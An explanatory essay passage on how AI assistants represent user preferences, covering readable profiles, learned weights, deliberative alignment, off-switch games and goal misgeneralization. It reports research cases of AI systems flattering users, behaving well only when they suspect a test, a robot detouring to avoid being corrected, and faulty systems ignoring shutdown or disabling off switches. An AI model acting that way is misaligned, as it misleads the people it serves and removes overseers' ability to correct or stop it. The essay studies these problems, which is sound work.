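The test probably favoured written notes, because the simulated user's tastes were short written phrases that a note could capture completely. A real person's tastes may not fit in a note so completely. Even so, the right phrase was the closest match to CIPHER's note less than half the time (guessing would give 20 per cent for summaries and 25 per cent for emails). In a small check, seven human judges preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the assistant that used past edits in 73 per cent of pairs. Gao and colleagues point out that users could view and change the notes, but nobody in the experiments did so.

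Having real users changes the picture. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic Llama model;

- the same model after direct preference optimisation on everyone's ratings together;

- a version that also learned a set of numbers for each person from her own ratings;

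- a Llama model with a written profile of the person in its prompt, based on her demographic details and, for half the participants, a summary of her stated preferences and past conversations.

When people compared the first answers, they chose the model with learned personal numbers 31.8 per cent of the time, the one trained on pooled ratings 28.5 per cent, the generic model 22.0 per cent and the one with a written profile 17.7 per cent. So the written profile did worse than no personalisation. The best model's estimate of each person was explicit by design, but it consisted of ten learned vectors that nobody could read.

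This result is weaker evidence against readable profiles than it seems, partly because the models with profiles wrote the shortest answers and people liked longer ones. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the profile's disadvantage in people's choices was no longer statistically significant. The two fine-tuned models had also learned from thousands of ratings what people in general like. Most of their advantage came from that, and learning about the individual added only a little.

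The training also taught the fine-tuned models to flatter people and agree with them more than the other models did, and people gave them higher ratings for it. Someone who objected to this could cross out "enjoys flattery" if she found it in her written profile, which she couldn't do if the preference were stored in a network's weights.

People seem willing to maintain such descriptions. When shown what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences, and 47 per cent edited it. They also rated methods that rely on their explicit judgements as more acceptable (74 out of 100) than methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or demographics (53). But this comparison was about where the evidence comes from, and a system that learns unreadable numbers from a person's ratings relies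 on explicit judgements as much as one that keeps a written profile.

### Readable and wrong

A profile in plain English can still misdescribe its subject. In an example from *POPI* (2025), a language model summarised an elementary school child's choices between answers and reported a preference for formal, structured language with clear definitions. After training, it reported a preference for simple definitions, basic examples and an informal tone. Anyone who knew the child would have spotted the mistake in the first summary immediately. If the same mistake had been in a vector of numbers, an engineer would have had to notice that the answers were too difficult and then work out why.

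Preferences stored as numbers can be readable if each number has a clear meaning. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a person's reward function as a weighted sum of basic reward functions learned from data. A few comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights. GPT-4 labelled each basic function after seeing the answers that scored highest and lowest on it. A user could then see a weight for conciseness and turn it down. But the label is GPT-4's guess about what a network rewards, and most of the experiments used language models in place of people.

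*PREFER* (2026) learned similar profiles for ten users over 100 rounds of feedback and used them to select evidence from product reviews. The selected evidence matched the users' hidden preferences with a similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for a profile that gave every aspect equal weight. Readable weights therefore worked better than no personalisation, but a less readable method might have worked better still.

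### What a traveller's own words reveal

A traveller who corrects her profile will probably do it by talking to the assistant, which then has to turn her words into weights. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* tested how well a system can do this. In each of 813 games, one person received eight weights, hidden from her partner, for features such as airline and price. She described the flight she wanted from a set of three, and the partner tried to learn her preferences well enough to choose for her in later sets.

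The researchers' model assumed that people choose their words for two reasons. If u is what she says, then

p(u | θ) = α × p_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × p_reward(u | θ).

The first term covers words meant to identify a particular flight, and the second covers words meant to describe her tastes. The researchers set α to one half. Suppose she asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive. Her choice alone suggests that she may like expensive flights, but her words suggest that she chose it for the airline and leave open whether she would rather pay less.

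They then tested the inferred weights on 1,000 new sets of three flights. Weights inferred only from the flights people asked for picked the right flight 52.8 per cent of the time, weights inferred only from descriptions 57.8 per cent, and weights inferred from both 59.1 per cent. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the others, would have given 60.2 per cent. Descriptions helped most at the start, because people mention their strongest preferences first. Later descriptions tended to repeat earlier ones, while the flights people chose kept providing evidence about their other preferences.

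Even sincere statements of preference leave much of θ undetermined. The assistant can infer from "I care more about time than you think" which way to move θ_time, but not how far. The traveller could type in a number instead, if she knew what an hour was worth to her. The assistant might check the new setting better by showing her which bookings it would change.

### Written rules for a model's conduct

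AI companies also write down how their models should treat everybody. Anthropic uses a constitution in training its Claude models. The January 2026 version describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and explains why. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, describes how the company intends its models to behave, including whose instructions should prevail when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree.

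Neither document contains a particular person's θ. They are closer to the role-based norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, and set out how much weight a model should give to a user's requests. Because both are public, an outsider who dislikes something a model does can check whether the company intended it, and so whether to dispute the policy or ask the company to fix a fault.

An assistant reads a profile in its prompt each time it answers, so an edit takes effect at once. A constitution, however, affects the model mainly through training, much like a reward model that developers discard afterwards. If Anthropic changed a paragraph of its constitution, models already in use would behave as before unless the company also put the new text in their prompts.

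OpenAI's work on what it calls deliberative alignment tried to make the written text do more. Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, note that models had usually learned safety standards indirectly, by inferring them from large numbers of labelled answers. They trained OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on the standards themselves:

1. A model receives the relevant part of the safety specification with a request, and writes out reasoning that refers to it before answering.

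2. A second model, which also has the specification, selects the good examples.

3. The researchers remove the specification from the prompts and train the model on the selected examples, so that it has to recall the text.

4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that has the specification scoring the answers.

The resulting o1 model resisted more attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers than GPT-4o did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. This is impressive because those two goals usually conflict. But unlike GPT-4o, o1 also reasons before answering, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from knowing the text.

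### Is the stated value the one at work?

A model can state a rule and act on something else. When the rule is a note in the prompt, it is easy to test whether the model uses it by changing the note and checking whether the output changes. In the experiments with CIPHER, giving the assistant the user's true preference reduced editing by 86 per cent for summaries and 94 per cent for emails, so the written preference clearly affected the output.

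Values that a model acquired in training are harder to test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) wrote a short specification that prohibits covert actions, such as lying to developers or secretly breaking a rule. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to recall it and reason from it. Across a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

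These large reductions extended to situations unlike the training examples. But the trained models also reasoned more often that somebody was testing them. Adding such thoughts to the models' written reasoning made covert actions less common, and removing them made covert actions more common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a different rule, such as "behave well when this looks like a test", which a model could follow while quoting the specification.

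The objection holds against anyone who treats a recited rule as proof of a motive, but the written rule is still useful. Without it, the researchers would have had no agreed standard for what counts as a covert action, and outsiders would have had no basis for calling the remaining cases failures.

### An assistant that avoids being corrected

Even an accurate, readable estimate is of limited use if the assistant resists changes to it. An essay on Arbital describes a robot that has to deliver a package to either its user's home or office. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to home being the right destination. It picks the reward function that best explains its observations so far and maximises that function.

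One route to the house passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If she sees the robot, she may tell it to go to the office. A robot that maximised its chance of delivering to the right place would favour this route, because her answer would raise that chance from 60 to 100 per cent. But this robot is currently maximising a reward function that rewards only delivery to the house. It predicts that meeting her might lead it to go to the office, which scores zero, so it will accept a penalty for taking a detour to avoid her.

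This robot has an explicit estimate of what its user wants, but it acts on its best guess as though it were certain. The essay offers two remedies. The robot could learn that people don't like robots to dodge them, and treat that as one more preference. Or its builders could define its goal as whatever the user turns out to want in light of all the evidence, including evidence it has yet to receive. The user's answer would then help the robot pursue that goal without changing it.

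### The off-switch game

The second remedy is the idea behind assistance games. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when it gives a machine a reason to accept correction. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Suppose the flight assistant is considering a non-refundable fare. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the flight suits the traveller, which would be worth £50 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that it doesn't, which would cost her £80.

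| What the assistant does | If the flight suits her (70%) | If it doesn't (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books without asking | £50 | −£80 | £11 |
| Proposes it and waits | £50 | £0 | £35 |
| Does nothing | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Waiting is better by £24, the average loss that her veto prevents (30 per cent of £80). Nobody has to program the assistant to respect the veto, because its goal is the best result for her and her veto is evidence of what that is.

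In general, let U be the value of the action to the person and π(U) the probability that she allows it. The gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the assistant's beliefs. If she always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks that the action could turn out to be either good or bad for her.

People make mistakes. If the traveller decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth £35 − £59e on average, which is still better than booking immediately as long as e is below 41 per cent. If the assistant is instead 98 per cent sure that the flight suits her, booking immediately is worth £47.40 and waiting is worth £49 − £50.60e. The assistant will then wait only if she errs less than about 3 per cent of the time. If it is completely certain, it will book without waiting for her decision whenever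 there is any chance that she will err.

Sometimes it is right for a system to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Making a system less certain than the evidence warrants can make it safer, but also less useful. An assistant that doubts everything gives the traveller no useful proposals, and this loss of usefulness grows with the number of options it has to choose between.

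The argument doesn't require a component that stores preferences. Suppose a network learned the average score of each action after each history, as in the table of flight scores. If "propose and wait" were one of the actions, the network could learn that this action scores well when the history is ambiguous. But an explicit set of probabilities lets people see how sure the assistant is, and ask why it is 98 per cent sure after three bookings.

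### When the assistant has the wrong model

The assistant's reason to defer depends on its beliefs, so mistaken beliefs can remove that reason. Suppose the traveller is afraid of small aircraft, but the assistant's reward function includes only price and time. The assistant may become certain that a cheap, quick flight on a small plane suits her, and will then treat her veto as a mistake. More data may not help, just as it didn't with the traveller who was neither thrifty nor impatient.

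In simulations in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot was less obedient than it should be if its model omitted something people care about, and more obedient if its model included irrelevant features. The paper therefore recommends erring on the side of a more complicated model. A robot with extra features in its model still did better for its owner than one that obeyed every order, but a robot whose model lacked features could do worse.

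*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a small programming error can do in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a basic kind of assistance game. In its example, a cautious action earns 1 and a risky one earns 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In one system out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. Such a system calculates that the risky action earns 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says, even if she tells it to shut down. In 5 per cent of games she loses 50 as a result, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game can earn her more than 2, she loses on average whatever she does.

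Carey then supposes that the builders hard-code the system to shut down on command. The person orders the cautious action, and orders a shutdown if the system disobeys. She now earns 1 in nine games out of ten and nothing in the other, an average of 0.9. This fix fails if the faulty system can avoid the places where the shutdown button works. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a correct system would then shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it expects to lose works only if avoiding the button leaves the system slightly worse off, since a faulty system will avoid the button for even a tiny benefit.

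A person who read the reward function might well notice a wrong sign, which is a real advantage, but an off switch is meant for errors that nobody noticed. Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works, so that shutdown doesn't depend on the whole model of human preferences being right. Anthropic takes a similar approach in its written constitution, asking Claude not to undermine human oversight even when Claude is confident in its own judgement, because imperfect training could have given it mistaken values without its knowing.

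Private information can also remove the reason to defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the machine each know things the other doesn't, so the machine may have a reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the flight assistant may know that a strike is about to close the other airport but have no way to tell the traveller before she vetoes the booking. The paper also shows that the machine doesn't always defer more when the person knows more or the machine knows less.

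Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide for itself. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool. He said that building current systems as solutions to them wouldn't meaningfully reduce the most extreme risks, because inference methods were not yet good enough to track the kinds of uncertainty that matter.

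### A robot that can't take the hint

According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Nate Soares and colleagues originally defined a corrigible system as one that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and tends to repair its safety measures if they break. Recent work on assistance games concerns a more modest requirement, that a person should be able to communicate what she means.

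*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of four blocks. They have already stacked two. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

Suppose the person wants A and puts a block at the side. An ordinary goal-inferring robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. Someone who wanted A would certainly have started at the side, and someone who wanted B would have done so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A was b, it is now

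b / [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b / (1 + b).

If b was 0.25, the probability rises only to 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot treats this as proof that she wants B and adds one at the side. Whenever b is below a third, no move of hers can stop the robot from building the wrong shape, however rational it assumes her to be. The robot has an explicit estimate of her goal and updates it correctly given its assumptions, but she still can't correct it in time.

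Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that assumes she knows it is watching. Someone who wanted B would put her block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean she wants A. In the limit of perfect rationality, one move communicates either goal, whatever the robot believed at first. They prove that this approach is optimal for a class of games in which the person loses nothing by sending the signal.

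The test is a toy problem with two shapes, and the method assumes that people consider what their moves signal. A person who wants B but starts at the side without thinking about signals would mislead this robot, which would put its block at the side too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that others have worried about this sensitivity. They reply that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. That seems right if the person has moves left to correct a misunderstanding, but in this example the robot has already placed the last block.

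### The coin at the end of the level

Wrong or overconfident estimates are one source of danger. Another is a system that has learned a goal nobody can read. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it reliably.

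The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the goal its builders intended did not. Its training scores had not revealed the problem, because an agent whose goal was the coin and one whose goal was the end of the level would have behaved identically in training.

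A separate reward function did not prevent this. CoinRun had a correct one, which rewarded the agent only for touching the coin, but the policy trained on it learned a different goal. A reward model learned from recordings of expert players could have made the same mistake, since every recording would have fitted both goals.

With a reward model, the builders could also have given it pictures of levels with the coin moved and checked what it scored highly, without running an agent. If the system had kept the reward model and planned with it, they could have corrected the goal without changing the agent's knowledge of jumping and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. But each of these remedies requires somebody to think of moving the coin.

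A sentence such as "run to the right-hand end" would have shown the mistake to someone who had never thought of that test. A readable preference could also reveal a mistake in a flight assistant trained on data from a region where the cheapest flight always left from the nearest airport. Thrifty travellers could give the assistant perfect ratings for years, until a budget airline opened a cheaper route from the next town and the assistant kept booking from the nearest airport. A traveller who read "prefers the nearest airport" in her profile could correct it before the route opened.
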